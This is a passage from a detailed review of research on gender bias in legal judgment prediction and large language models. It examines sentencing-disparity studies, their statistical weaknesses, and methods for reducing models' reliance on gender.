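Comparing two judges for gender with seven for region tends to make gender seem less important than region. If both mattered equally, the ratio in the table would be about 0.64. All nine ratios are lower, so the number of judges does not fully explain the difference between gender and region.

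The amount of data accounts for more of the difference. For seven of the nine crimes, the regional groups were smaller than the gender groups, and for two crimes they were smaller by a factor of ten. A model trained on fewer cases makes noisier predictions, which raises the disagreement between regions. Drug trafficking has the lowest ratio, but this is weaker evidence for the conclusion than it looks because each regional group had 2,000 cases and each gender group had 5,000. Only theft and intentional injury had regional and gender groups of the same size, and their ratios are the closest to 0.64.

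A simulation that Wang and colleagues ran to validate LInCo offers a better benchmark. They gave every virtual judge the same cases with the same sentences, so that any disagreement had to come from chance in the training procedure. The scores were still well above zero:

| | Theft | Intentional injury |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, identical sentences | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| Men's and women's judges, real cases | 0.220 | 0.163 |
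| Seven judges, identical sentences | 0.325 | 0.228 |
| Seven regional judges, real cases | 0.376 | 0.274 |

The gender scores exceed the benchmark by only 0.020 and 0.010. When Wang and colleagues repeated the simulation, the two-judge scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.028 for theft and 0.025 for injury, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The regional scores exceed their benchmark by 0.051 and 0.046. Since each figure is an average of seven runs, the regional excess is probably real. Wang and colleagues therefore seem right that region matters more for these two crimes, but most of both the gender and regional scores is noise.

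Gender may still have an effect, because LInCo is poor at detecting moderate differences. In another version of the simulation, one judge's sentences averaged 10% below the originals and the other's 10% above. This gap, about a fifth of the average sentence, raised the score for theft only from 0.200 to 0.214 and the score for injury from 0.153 to 0.169. LInCo could therefore miss the gaps that researchers found in court records after controls, such as 8.7% in Norway and 23% in American drug cases.

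Wang and colleagues defend the measure by noting that its score had a correlation of 0.94 or more with the size of the artificial difference. But they included differences so extreme that one judge's sentences averaged close to zero and the other's averaged twice the original. A measure can track differences of that size and still fail to detect a realistic one.

A high score would also be hard to interpret. The judges in the invented robbery dataset are impartial, but the best predictions for men and women from unclear descriptions would give a LInCo of about 0.21, even without noise from training.

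The results for traffic offences and picking quarrels are harder to attribute to noise. When Wang and colleagues randomly divided one region's cases into seven groups, the disagreement scores for these offences were 0.127 and 0.145. The two gender judges scored 0.251 and 0.351, although two judges should disagree less than seven. One possible reason is that regions punished these offences very differently. If the gender groups mixed cases from many regions, both judges would have learned from less consistent sentences. The missing comparison is a random split of the same mixed cases into two groups.

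Wang and colleagues reported that gender mattered much less than region, and that sentences were generally more consistent for serious crimes. Chalkidis and colleagues later cited the study for the opposite conclusions, writing that it found severe fairness gaps between genders, particularly for more serious crimes.

### Reducing disagreement between regions

Wang and colleagues also used LInCo to evaluate two ways of making the virtual judges agree, but they tested these only for region. In the simpler method, all seven judges shared one component that processed the text and was trained on cases from every region. Only the final layer, which converts that component's output into a prison term, was specific to each region. With the prison-term network that Huajie Chen's group designed in 2019, the LInCo score for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056, and the average error fell from 6.7 to 5.2 months.

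The other method also trained the shared component to prevent a second model from identifying the region. With this method, the score was 0.128, and the average error rose to 7.4 months. Wang and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy, because a model that ignores region cannot reproduce real differences between regions. With BERT, a widely used language model, this method lowered the score more than the simpler one did, but both reductions were modest.

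These drops overstate how much regional bias the methods removed. Seven judges trained separately on identical sentences scored 0.325, so most of the original 0.376 may have been chance disagreement. Judges that share most of their parameters are less likely to disagree by chance. LInCo also would not detect a bias that all the judges shared, such as longer terms for men.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

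No published test of a model trained on criminal judgments appears to report whether its predicted prison terms rise or fall when the defendant is changed from a woman to a man. Two recent studies come close. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) examines general-purpose language models, which were trained on far more than court judgments. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) covers legal judgment prediction and draws on a collection of more than 600 demographic descriptors, but it concentrates on characteristics such as religion, race and nationality because earlier research had focused on gender.

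El Kacemi and colleagues measured gender gaps in a model trained on the European human rights cases. Across seven articles of the Convention, the demographic parity gap averaged 0.149 and the equalised odds gap 0.216, where 1 is the maximum. But they formed the groups by searching the documents for 40 gender keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test documents contained at least one. The gaps are therefore between documents with and without a keyword, not between male and female applicants. Documents without one might more often concern companies, for example, whose complaints involve different rights.

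The study is more useful as a guide to testing. El Kacemi and colleagues trained each version of their model five times from different random starting points. A technique meant to reduce stereotyping seemed to improve accuracy in one run, but average accuracy across all five was slightly lower. A gender gap measured in a single run could be equally misleading. The technique also made explanations of the model's predictions less faithful to how the model worked, while the gender gaps hardly changed, so inspecting explanations is no substitute for measuring the gaps.

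The closest recent work on criminal courts is *From Arraignment to Resolution*, which trained a model on 2,533 cases in an American city. The model predicts what will happen at the next hearing, including whether the court will impose a jail sentence, but not its length. The defendant's gender, race and age are among the inputs. The researchers replaced one input at a time and measured the average change in the predicted probabilities. The change was 0.0032 for the number of prior cases, 0.0017 for age and 0.0009 for race, but they reported no figure for gender.

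The researchers did report the direction of some effects. For instance, the model gave Black defendants a higher probability of a finding of probable cause, meaning enough evidence for the case to proceed. In a separate experiment, they removed gender, race and age together, and the F1 score fell only from 0.572 to 0.568, within the normal variation between runs. The three fields therefore add little to accuracy, but the model may still use gender, since the clerks' notes in its input may contain pronouns. The researchers did not compare error rates for men and women, and they caution that low sensitivity to demographic details does not establish equal performance across groups.

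## Do large language models sentence men and women differently?

Some large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give men and women different prison terms on the same facts. Which sex gets the longer term depends on the model. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from models released in 2024 and early 2025.

### Why the cause is harder to trace

A researcher who trains a network on CAIL2018 can count the men and women in it, compare their crimes and sentences, and look for the imbalance that the network learned. Outsiders can rarely do this for a large language model, because they don't know what most of its training text is. That text may include court judgments, but also news reports, novels and online arguments. Later training to discourage stereotypes could also reverse a link between gender and punishment. If the model gives men longer sentences,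 court records are therefore only one possible source of the difference.

The task also differs, because researchers usually tell a large language model to act as the judge or ask it for a verdict, instead of asking what a court decided. If courts treat women more leniently, a shorter term for a woman may accurately predict the court's sentence but still be unfair when the model is asked to decide the case itself.

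### 1,100 Chinese judgments with the details changed

The largest test is *LLMs on Trial*, which introduced the JudiFair dataset. Legal experts chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's religion and the judge's age. The researchers wrote each of the attributes' 161 possible values into each of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions. To test for gender bias, they inserted a statement that the defendant was male, female or non-binary and left the other facts unchanged.

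The study tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized. The prompt told the model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law, give the sentence in months, and assume that any sentencing factor not mentioned in the text, such as surrender or remorse, was absent. In the invented robbery dataset, gender was useful because it stood in for missing facts. A model that treated unmentioned factors as absent would have no missing facts to guess, but the study did not check whether the models did this.

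For each model, the researchers then fitted a regression. Leaving out the term for non-binary defendants, it is:

log(term + 1) = constant + *a* × female + case effect

The case effect is a separate number for each judgment. It accounts for everything the versions of one case have in common, so *a* depends only on how the female version differs from the male version. For example, an *a* of 0.108 means the female version received a term about 11.4% longer.

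The main analysis covers 15 of the models, with the randomness of their answers set to the minimum. The defendant's gender had a statistically significant effect in nine of them.

| Model | Released | *a* | Woman's term compared with man's | Difference on a 60-month term | Average error against real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | May 2024 | +0.108 | 11.4% longer | +7.0 months | 56 months |
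| Qwen2.5 7B | Oct 2024 | +0.104 | 11.0% longer | +6.7 months | 80 months |
| Mistral NeMo | July 2024 | +0.078 | 8.1% longer | +4.9 months | 59 months |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | Jan 2025 | +0.072 | 7.5% longer | +4.6 months | 46 months |
| GLM 4 Flash | Aug 2024 | +0.055 | 5.7% longer | +3.4 months | 73 months |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | Oct 2024 | +0.041 | 4.2% longer | +2.6 months | 57 months |
| GLM 4 | Jan 2024 | −0.028 | 2.8% shorter | −1.7 months | 60 months |
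| Phi 4 | Jan 2025 | −0.030 | 3.0% shorter | −1.8 months | 48 months |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sept 2024 | −0.045 | 4.4% shorter | −2.7 months | 62 months |

Three other models, Llama 3.1 8B, LFM 7B and Mistral Small 3, showed no significant effect. The detailed tables omit some or all of the results for the remaining three models.

The researchers concluded that where gender mattered, models generally treated women more leniently, but in their own coefficients, six of the nine models gave women longer terms, and the largest effects were all in that direction. A coding error could explain the conflict. The same six models also gave ethnic-minority defendants terms 5.5% to 13% shorter than Han Chinese defendants, so the researchers may have mixed up the groups for those models. Their robustness checks would not have caught this, because they counted the attributes with significant effects without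 comparing the direction of those effects. JudiFair is good evidence that gender changes the sentence in many of these models, but it is poor evidence about which gender benefits until someone checks the raw predictions.

The edit may also have caused part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that the inserted statement sometimes conflicted with the rest of the case, and they told the models to give the statement priority. Most defendants in Chinese criminal data are men. If a description still mentioned the defendant's wife, the female version would contain an apparent contradiction that the male version did not, and some models might give a different sentence because of it.

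The gender differences of a few months are small compared with the models' general inaccuracy. Their average error was about 65 months, and their average percentage error was 219%. A prediction can't be more than 100% too short, so the models must often have predicted terms far longer than the real ones. A man or woman who relied on one of these models would usually be misled by years.

### Did the models learn this from court records?

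The researchers argue that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, but the support for this is thin for gender. Besides the problem with the direction, the study they cite concerns jurors' decisions in a child sexual abuse case, not prison terms set by Chinese judges. Results also differ within two model families. Qwen2.5 72B gave women shorter terms while the smaller Qwen2.5 7B gave them longer ones, and GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash differed in the same way. Models from one developer probably share much of their training text, so if they had simply absorbed the gap in court records, their biases should at least run in the same direction.

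The researchers' second argument is that more accurate models showed bias on more attributes, which they take as a sign that models pick up bias as they learn how real courts decide. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased attributes is about −0.70. But it depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error (111 months) and the fewest biased attributes (12). Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, which could be due to chance with only 14 models.

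LFM 40B may also look unbiased only because its answers were erratic. Changing an attribute altered its answer 59% of the time, and that much variation makes effects harder to detect. The link between accuracy and bias does not hold for gender alone either. Qwen2.5 7B, the least accurate of the nine models in the table, had one of the two largest gender effects.

The researchers' own findings fit the mirror theory worst. Chinese judgments rarely mention anyone's sexual orientation, yet Phi 4 gave gay defendants terms about 4% longer than heterosexual ones. LFM 7B gave terms about 40% shorter when the text described the judge as penniless than when the judge had savings of a million yuan. A model could hardly have learned that from judgments, which do not discuss the judge's savings. The researchers accept that bias need not come from court records. It could come from other text, or from the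 kind of instability that made Legal-BERT change its prediction because of a bracket. Either could also produce a gender effect.

### One stolen smartphone

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, took the opposite approach and used the same crime throughout. They wrote an indictment in Polish for the theft of a smartphone from a shop. Security guards stop the thief about 50 metres from the door, the phone is undamaged, and the defendant admits they could not afford it. The defendant was always a warehouse worker in Warsaw, born in 1991, with no criminal record, and only the name and gender changed. Each set contained between 50 and 100 indictments, and the researchers asked only for a verdict.

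The table gives the average results in months. The *p*-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

| Model | Prison term, women / men | *p* | Suspended term, women / men | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 / 8.86 | 0.098 | 26.40 / 25.33 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 / 6.00 | 0.182 | 20.85 / 23.36 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 / 4.97 | 0.669 | 14.76 / 16.30 | 0.953 |

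All three models gave men longer prison terms, but none of those differences is statistically significant. The only significant result is that Llama gave men longer suspended terms (*p* = 0.012). This is weak evidence, because with six comparisons there is about a 7% chance of at least one *p*-value that low even if gender makes no difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers also varied defendants' birthplace. For defendants born in the Middle East or Africa, Gemma sentenced women to an average of 2.38 months and men to 3.67. This difference has a *p*-value of 0.0068, but it too is one of many comparisons. Mixtral's results here are unreliable because they match Llama's almost to the hundredth of a month and contradict Mixtral's results in the first experiment.

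Sentences for the same theft varied more at random than by gender. Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months, with the middle half between 6 and 12 months, so comparing one answer for a man with one for a woman cannot show whether the model treats them differently. Even a firm result would apply only to one minor theft without violence or injury, and to models from 2023 and 2024.

### Dividing a child's time between parents

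Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested slightly newer models on a Czech divorce. The models had to propose how to divide the children's time between the parents, which, like sentencing, involves turning disputed conduct into a number. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers attributed one of nine problems to one parent, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence or moving the children to Prague without the other's consent. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

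The neutral version matters because Eve and Adam differed in more than their names. Eve, like Parent2, had taken parental leave and earned less. Subtracting the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 from the gap between Eve and Adam removes the effect of leave and earnings. The table shows the average percentage of time that a parent with a problem received.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Gap due to names, in points |
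|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but for Llama the neutral version contains the same gap. The subtraction could also hide some bias, because a model may treat the parent who took leave as the mother. Harašta and colleagues did not test for significance and describe their results as preliminary.

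Claude Haiku gave Eve and Adam almost the same average share of the children's time, about 36%, when the problem was depression, drug use, drinking, debt or gaming. The entire gap between them comes from the other four problems. When the parent repeatedly hurt the children, Claude Haiku gave Adam 8% of their time, Eve 67% and Parent2 3%.

It would be very surprising for a model to send children to live mainly with the parent who beats them, and a recording error seems at least as likely. When the parent was violent to the other parent, Eve received 68% and Parent2 received 30%, which is about what we would expect if the program had stored Adam's share under Eve's name. Checking the original responses would resolve this, but the researchers generally did not keep them.

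If the preference for mothers is real, it could reflect Czech practice. Mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. The custody result can't be used to predict bias in robbery cases, where court practice differs and the stereotype of the dangerous man may matter more than that of the caring mother.

### Accuracy in human rights cases

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared how well eight models identified violations for male and female applicants, using the European human rights cases that Chalkidis and colleagues had used. Gender produced the smallest disparities of the three attributes examined. The largest gender disparity was 2.4 points, for GPT-4.1, compared with up to 10.6 points for the defendant state and 8.7 for the applicant's age.

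GPT-4.1's F1 score was 64.9 for one gender and about 69.7 for the other. This gap of nearly five points is twice the 2.4 figure, because with two groups the measure is half the difference between their scores. The published results do not show which gender had the lower score. The researchers compared different cases instead of changing the applicant's gender within the same case, so the men's cases may also have been easier or harder than the women's. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

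### Checking facts in debt cases

Gender made almost no difference in one court task. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built a tool for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When someone sued by a debt collector does not respond, the court can rule for the collector by default only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. The tool uses GPT-4.1 to check seven of them, such as whether the evidence supports the claimed date of the last payment. It quotes the documents behind each answer, and court staff make the decision.

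To test for bias, the researchers replaced the defendant's name throughout the files of 155 cases. They ran each case eight times, with names typical of women and men in four racial groups. The largest difference in average accuracy between any two groups was 0.0076, about three quarters of a percentage point, between female and male names. In a statistical test, every difference fell within two percentage points.

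Worledge and colleagues suggest that factual questions, with answers tied to quotations, leave less room for bias than open-ended opinions do. This is plausible because a model can determine whether a complaint states the date of the last payment by reading the text, and the defendant's gender does not help it do so. To choose a prison term, it has to weigh the facts because the text does not contain a right answer, and anything else in the text can affect its judgment. But the researchers did not give GPT-4.1 an open-ended task on the same cases, so they did not test this explanation.

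Their measure could also miss some bias. *LLMs on Trial* gives the example of a model that predicts 100 months for a man and 200 for a woman when the court gave both 150. The two errors are equal, but the model favours the man. Equal accuracy in debt cases could likewise hide mistakes that help one gender and hurt the other. The tool was 87% to 98% accurate on each requirement, which limits how much bias could be hidden.

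Gender can affect a model's answer even when the model must choose from a fixed set. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven models assign priority levels to emergency calls. When the caller reported being followed home, the models on average gave the call a higher priority if the victim was female. The results were mixed when the perpetrator was a woman. Although the answer is only a level on a scale, choosing it requires judging how dangerous the situation is.

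In robbery cases, "Did the robber carry a gun?" resembles the debt questions, while "How serious was the violence?" is closer to the emergency calls. A model might treat men and women the same on the first question but differently on the second. Models can also get narrow questions wrong for reasons unrelated to gender. For example, the fine-tuned Qwen model in *PROSE* treated every bare accusation as proof.

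### Newer models, but not in court

No published study appears to have given models released in 2026 the same criminal cases with male and female defendants and reported the difference between their sentences in months. Existing tests of recent models cover blame, moral dilemmas and everyday decisions, and mostly find that models favour women.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models on personal disputes, each described by one of the people involved. All four were less likely to find the narrator guilty if the narrator was a woman. The other person's gender mattered more. If that person was a woman, the odds of a guilty verdict against the narrator were 2.7 times as high in one model and 9.2 times as high in GPT-5 mini. By comparison, the significant effects of a female victim in JudiFair ranged from a 1.4% shorter sentence to a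 5.2% longer one. A test that changes only the defendant's gender would miss any effect of the victim's.

*Harsher on Male?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on conflict scenarios and found more punitive responses to men than to women. The gap was wider in larger models, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce it. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), five of six models gave women a slightly higher probability of a favourable decision. The advantage was at most 0.10 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52.5%. As with sentencing bands, always choosing the most probable answer can enlarge a small preference. When the text gave no clue to a child's gender, one model gave "girl" an average probability of 59%, but in cases where its top answer was gendered, that answer was "girl" 89% of the time.

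Current models also differ greatly from one another. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) had models rate moral dilemmas about harming a man or a woman. For torture, GPT-5.5's average rating was 1.22 when the victim was a woman and 5.44 when the victim was a man. Claude Fable 5's averages were 5.00 for a woman and 5.10 for a man.

These results are a poor guide to how the same models would sentence a robber. Mekky and colleagues compared their eight models across nine areas, including medicine, law and recruitment, and found that a model with little bias in one area often had a lot in another.

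## Can the link be removed from a model?

Several methods can weaken a model's reliance on gender, but each has a drawback or only partly solves the problem. Researchers can edit the text, rebalance the training cases, change the training procedure or adjust the finished predictions. Most published tests of these methods measured whether a model was equally accurate for men and women, not whether it would predict the same prison term for both on the same facts. The invented robbery data illustrate how each method would affect a prison term.

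### Deleting or swapping the gender words

The most direct method is to remove gender from the fact description before the model reads it. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) did this in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* by replacing gendered pronouns with "they", titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" with "Mx", and people's names with a placeholder. Another option is to keep the gender words but add a second copy of every training case with the gender switched and the outcome unchanged, so that the gender words no longer help the model predict the outcome.

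Brandl and colleagues had a model identify people's medical professions from short biographies. To create an extreme link with gender, they built a training set in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. They compared five methods of making the model fairer. When they removed the gender words, the model scored above 60 out of 100 on both male nurses and female surgeons. Almost all the other methods scored 0 on male nurses, and their scores on female surgeons were between 15 and 49.

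Deleting gender words can therefore work well when those words are the source of the link, but it is less effective when other details reveal gender. Suppose the robbery descriptions no longer contain any gender words but still mention a type of job that 80% of the women and 10% of the men have. The job has nothing to do with the harm. Among cases that read as serious, the best prediction is now 54.5 months for a robber with that job and 56.5 for anyone else. Among cases that read as minor, the figures are 40.2 and 42.4. The model predicts a sentence about two months shorter for robbers with the job, and a swap test would not detect this because the job stays the same in both versions.

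Someone could also delete the job, but some details that suggest gender are legally relevant. For example, the fact that the drug couriers carried a package for a partner may also describe their role in the crime, which a judge may lawfully consider.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their causal diagrams. In the 2024 version of their paper, they say that changing the data, for instance by adding altered copies of cases, rules out only six of the ten unlawful rules that can fit the training cases, because the correlation between relevant and irrelevant information remains.

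### What a gender-blind model gets wrong

Removing gender has a second drawback, even if no proxies remain. In the invented data, the gender-blind model passes the swap test but overestimates women's terms by 4.2 months on average, because it still identifies the harm imperfectly. The table shows who gains and who loses when the descriptions indicate the harm correctly 80% of the time.

| Average error in the predicted term | Model uses gender | Model ignores gender |
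|---|---|---|
| Women who caused serious harm | 11.4 months too short | 6.7 too short |
| Women who caused minor harm | 4.9 too long | 8.8 too long |
| Men who caused serious harm | 6.2 too short | 6.7 too short |
| Men who caused minor harm | 9.4 too long | 8.8 too long |
| All women | 0 | 4.2 too long |
| All men | 0 | 0.5 too short |

The gender-blind model makes the same average error for men and women who caused the same harm. Its average for women is too high because it overestimates the terms of everyone who caused only minor harm, and 70 of the 100 women did. The model that uses gender would be more accurate for those 70 women but less accurate for the 30 who caused serious harm.

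Tools for predicting reoffending can overestimate women's risk in the same way, even though, according to *Man and machine*, they do not use gender as a predictor.

"Too long" here means longer than the court's sentence, which is a good standard only if the court treated women properly. Suppose the descriptions make the harm perfectly clear, but judges take six months off every woman's sentence. Because men make up most of the cases, a gender-blind model would predict 59.7 months for serious harm and 35.0 for minor harm. Women received 54 and 30, so the model overestimates their terms by five or six months, but its predictions for them almost match the sentences men received. If the leniency was unlawful, the model's "error" corrects it, although by giving women the harsher treatment.

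### Recording the harm better

As the earlier calculations showed, clearer descriptions of the harm make gender less useful to a model. They also shrink the gender-blind model's overestimate for women. The table gives that overestimate for descriptions of different quality, assuming impartial judges.

| How often the text indicates the harm correctly | Women's terms overestimated by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 months |
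| 90% | 2.4 months |
| 80% | 4.2 months |
| 70% | 5.5 months |

Courts could supply the medical grading of an injury, the type of weapon and the value of the stolen property as separate fields, instead of leaving a model to find them in the text. Isley and colleagues' admissions models suggest this could reduce gender bias, since the ones with more information about applicants showed almost none.

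Even perfect records of harm would leave the six-month difference in the data if judges treat women differently. A model given gender as an input would reproduce that difference, so researchers would have to remove gender as well. Better records also do little for the millions of judgments that courts have already written, unless someone goes back to the case files.

### Balancing the training cases

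Rebalancing changes how often each kind of case appears in training. To break the link, researchers have to make serious harm equally common in men's and women's cases in the training data. Equalizing the number of men and women is not enough, because copying women's cases leaves the proportion of serious ones unchanged.

Schrouff and colleagues define such joint balancing for a group and an outcome. With harm in place of the outcome, each case gets the weight:

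weight = P(harm) × P(gender) / P(harm and gender together)

In the invented data, 57% of all robbers caused serious harm, 10% were women, and 3% were women who caused serious harm. A woman's serious case therefore gets a weight of 0.57 × 0.10 / 0.03 = 1.9, and a woman's minor case gets 0.61. For men, serious cases get 0.95 and minor cases get 1.08. After weighting, 57% of cases involve serious harm for both men and women.

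When the descriptions are 80% reliable, the best model for the weighted data predicts 56.2 months for a case that reads as serious and 42.0 for one that reads as minor, whatever the robber's gender. The gender-blind model makes the same predictions. Joint balancing removes the reason to use gender, but the resulting model overestimates women's terms by 4.2 months on real cases. Joint balancing also does not correct label bias, so if judges took six months off women's sentences, the balanced data would still contain that difference.

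Instead of using weights, researchers can discard cases until all four combinations are the same size. Because only 30 women caused serious harm, this would leave 120 of the 1,000 cases. Researchers can also include each of those 30 cases 18 times to match the 540 serious cases among men, but a flexible model might then memorise them. If a combination is missing, there is nothing to copy. Among other methods, Brandl and colleagues tried copying examples of the less common gender within each profession, which could not help with male nurses because the artificial training set had none.

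Schrouff and colleagues showed when joint balancing works by testing it on the handwritten digits with coloured noise and on the reviews with altered words. The table gives accuracy on new examples in which the added feature no longer correlated with the answer.

| Experiment | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no balancing | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, joint balancing | 88.0% | 83.6% |
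| Digits, joint balancing, with a second correlated mark | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, joint balancing, with colour set by both digit and group | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, only the outcomes balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, joint balancing | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Joint balancing worked well on the plain digits, and the researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation. The method failed when they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, because they had balanced only the colour. The equivalent in robbery cases might be a dataset balanced by gender and harm, but with women's cases still coming mostly from lenient regions.

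The most complete failure came when the colour depended on both the digit and the group, so a single feature mixed the two. This could happen in a fact description if court clerks called the same push "violent" when a man did it and "desperate" when a woman did. The word would then contain information about both harm and gender, and no choice of weights could separate them.

Joint balancing can reduce accuracy, as the reviews show. Schrouff and colleagues note that the jointly balanced model was right 57.4% of the time on data like its own training data, compared with 65.8% for the model trained with balanced outcomes alone. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the 65.8% comes from data in which the altered words still helped predict the answer. On data where they didn't, the jointly balanced model was slightly better, although neither model did much better than chance.

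For tasks like this, where the text determines the outcome, Schrouff and colleagues recommend skipping the balancing and penalizing the model during training when its predictions depend on the group. This assumes that the link between group and outcome is purely spurious, but in robbery, men may really cause more harm. A penalty that made predictions independent of gender would enforce demographic parity, pushing the average predicted terms for men and women together even if their conduct differed.

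### Training for equal accuracy

Other methods leave the data alone and change the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, calculates the loss for men and women separately and gives more weight to whichever group the model currently predicts worse:

total loss = weight for men × loss for men + weight for women × loss for women

At every step, training multiplies each group's weight by *e* raised to the power of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If both weights start at 0.5, and the losses are 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, the weight for women rises to 0.55. It keeps rising as long as women's loss is higher.

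Group DRO aims for equal accuracy, which can lead a model to use gender. In the invented data, the gender-blind model has a slightly larger typical error for women than for men, and using gender reduces the error for women without changing it for men. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the larger error, so it would push the gender-blind model towards using gender. A method that people describe as promoting fairness could therefore make a model more likely to fail the swap test.

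Adversarial removal tries to hide gender from the part of the model that predicts the sentence. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the defendant's gender from the list of numbers that represents the document. The main model's loss is:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

The minus sign lowers the main model's loss when the adversary predicts gender badly, so training should remove information about gender from the representation. The number λ sets the weight of this term relative to accuracy.

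Taken to its limit, this method would also remove information about harm. In the invented data, men committed 95% of the serious robberies and 84% of the minor ones, so harm alone would give an adversary a slight clue to gender. Removing every trace of gender from the representation would therefore blur the difference between serious and minor robberies. A small λ avoids this but leaves some information about gender.

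### What happened on Chinese judgments

Chalkidis and colleagues tested these methods on about 104,000 cases from CAIL2018 in which the defendant's gender is known. They split the cases by date, using 80,000 for training (6,048 of them with female defendants) and the most recent 12,000 for the final test. The model had to predict one of six sentence bands rather than a number of months: no imprisonment, up to 12 months, up to 36, up to 60, up to 120, or more than 120.

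They compared ordinary training with five alternatives. The simplest put equal numbers of men's and women's cases in each training batch. Adversarial removal and group DRO are described above. V-REx adds a penalty when the loss varies between groups, and IRM penalises a model if the rule that suits one group would not suit the other. The researchers ran the same tests on the European human rights cases, where gender refers to the applicant's gender.

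The scores are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. "Disparity" is the standard deviation of the two groups' scores, which is half the difference between them.

| Training method | China: average / disparity / lower group | Europe: average / disparity / lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.2 / 0.6 / 60.1 | 57.5 / 3.1 / 54.4 |
| Equal numbers per batch | 59.4 / 0.7 / 59.1 | 57.8 / 3.3 / 54.5 |
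| Adversarial removal | 53.3 / 1.3 / 52.1 | 54.6 / 3.2 / 51.5 |
| Group DRO | 59.2 / 1.3 / 57.9 | 56.3 / 1.9 / 55.0 |
| IRM | 56.4 / 1.5 / 55.7 | 53.8 / 2.3 / 52.5 |
| V-REx | 58.5 / 0.7 / 58.3 | 54.6 / 2.0 / 53.2 |

None of the methods helped on the Chinese cases. Each one produced a lower average score, a lower score for the worse-off group and a larger disparity than ordinary training. But ordinary training left almost no gap to close, with scores of 60.3 for men and 60.1 for women, even though women were only 8% of the training cases. Across all the characteristics that Chalkidis and colleagues studied, in data from four countries or courts, the smallest groups had the lowest scores in only four out of ten comparisons.

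(The printed disparities are not all consistent with the other scores. For ordinary training on the Chinese cases, an average of 60.2 and a lower score of 60.1 imply a disparity of 0.1, not 0.6. One possible explanation is that the figures are averages over several training runs, and the lower-scoring gender changed from run to run.)

In the European cases, predictions scored clearly lower for men (54.4) than for women (60.6). Group DRO reduced the disparity from 3.1 to 1.9, but mostly by making predictions worse for women. If men were still the lower-scoring group, their score rose by 0.6 points while women's fell by about 3. The other methods that reduced the disparity, IRM and V-REx, lowered both groups' scores.

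Chalkidis and colleagues concluded that no method guaranteed fairness or consistently reduced the gaps between groups. They noted that the same methods had worked in earlier, more controlled experiments, and suggested that the methods fail on realistic data because both the groups and the outcomes are imbalanced and change over time.

The experiment does not show whether any of the models used gender to predict sentences. A model could add four months to every man's term and still score equally well for both genders, especially when it predicts bands as wide as five years. Adversarial removal is the only method in the table that directly targets information about gender, and the researchers did not report a swap test for it.

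### Changing how a model represents stereotypes

El Kacemi and colleagues tried a different kind of penalty on the European cases in 2026. The "SCM" in their paper's title stands for the Stereotype Content Model, a psychological theory that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. It does not refer to structural causal models, which causation researchers usually abbreviate the same way.

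They chose 38 pairs of opposites, half about warmth, such as "kind" and "cruel", and half about competence, such as "skilled" and "unskilled". When a pair appeared in a training batch, the method compared the lists of numbers that the model used to represent the two words. It then added a penalty:

penalty for a pair = max(0, similarity + 0.5)

Similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The penalty is zero only when the similarity is −0.5 or lower, so minimising the penalty pushes the two words apart. Training minimised the usual prediction loss plus λ times the average penalty.

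The gender gaps did not change meaningfully. Over five training runs, the average demographic parity gap went from 0.149 to 0.156, and the equalised odds gap went from 0.216 to 0.193, which is within the variation between runs. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a reduction of at least 0.05 in the demographic parity gap as meaningful, and no value of λ came close to that. As explained earlier, these gaps are a poor measure of how the model treats men and women.

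The method might not work because it separates "kind" from "cruel" but does not separate either word from "he" or "she". If a model associated men with cruelty, the penalty would leave that association in place.

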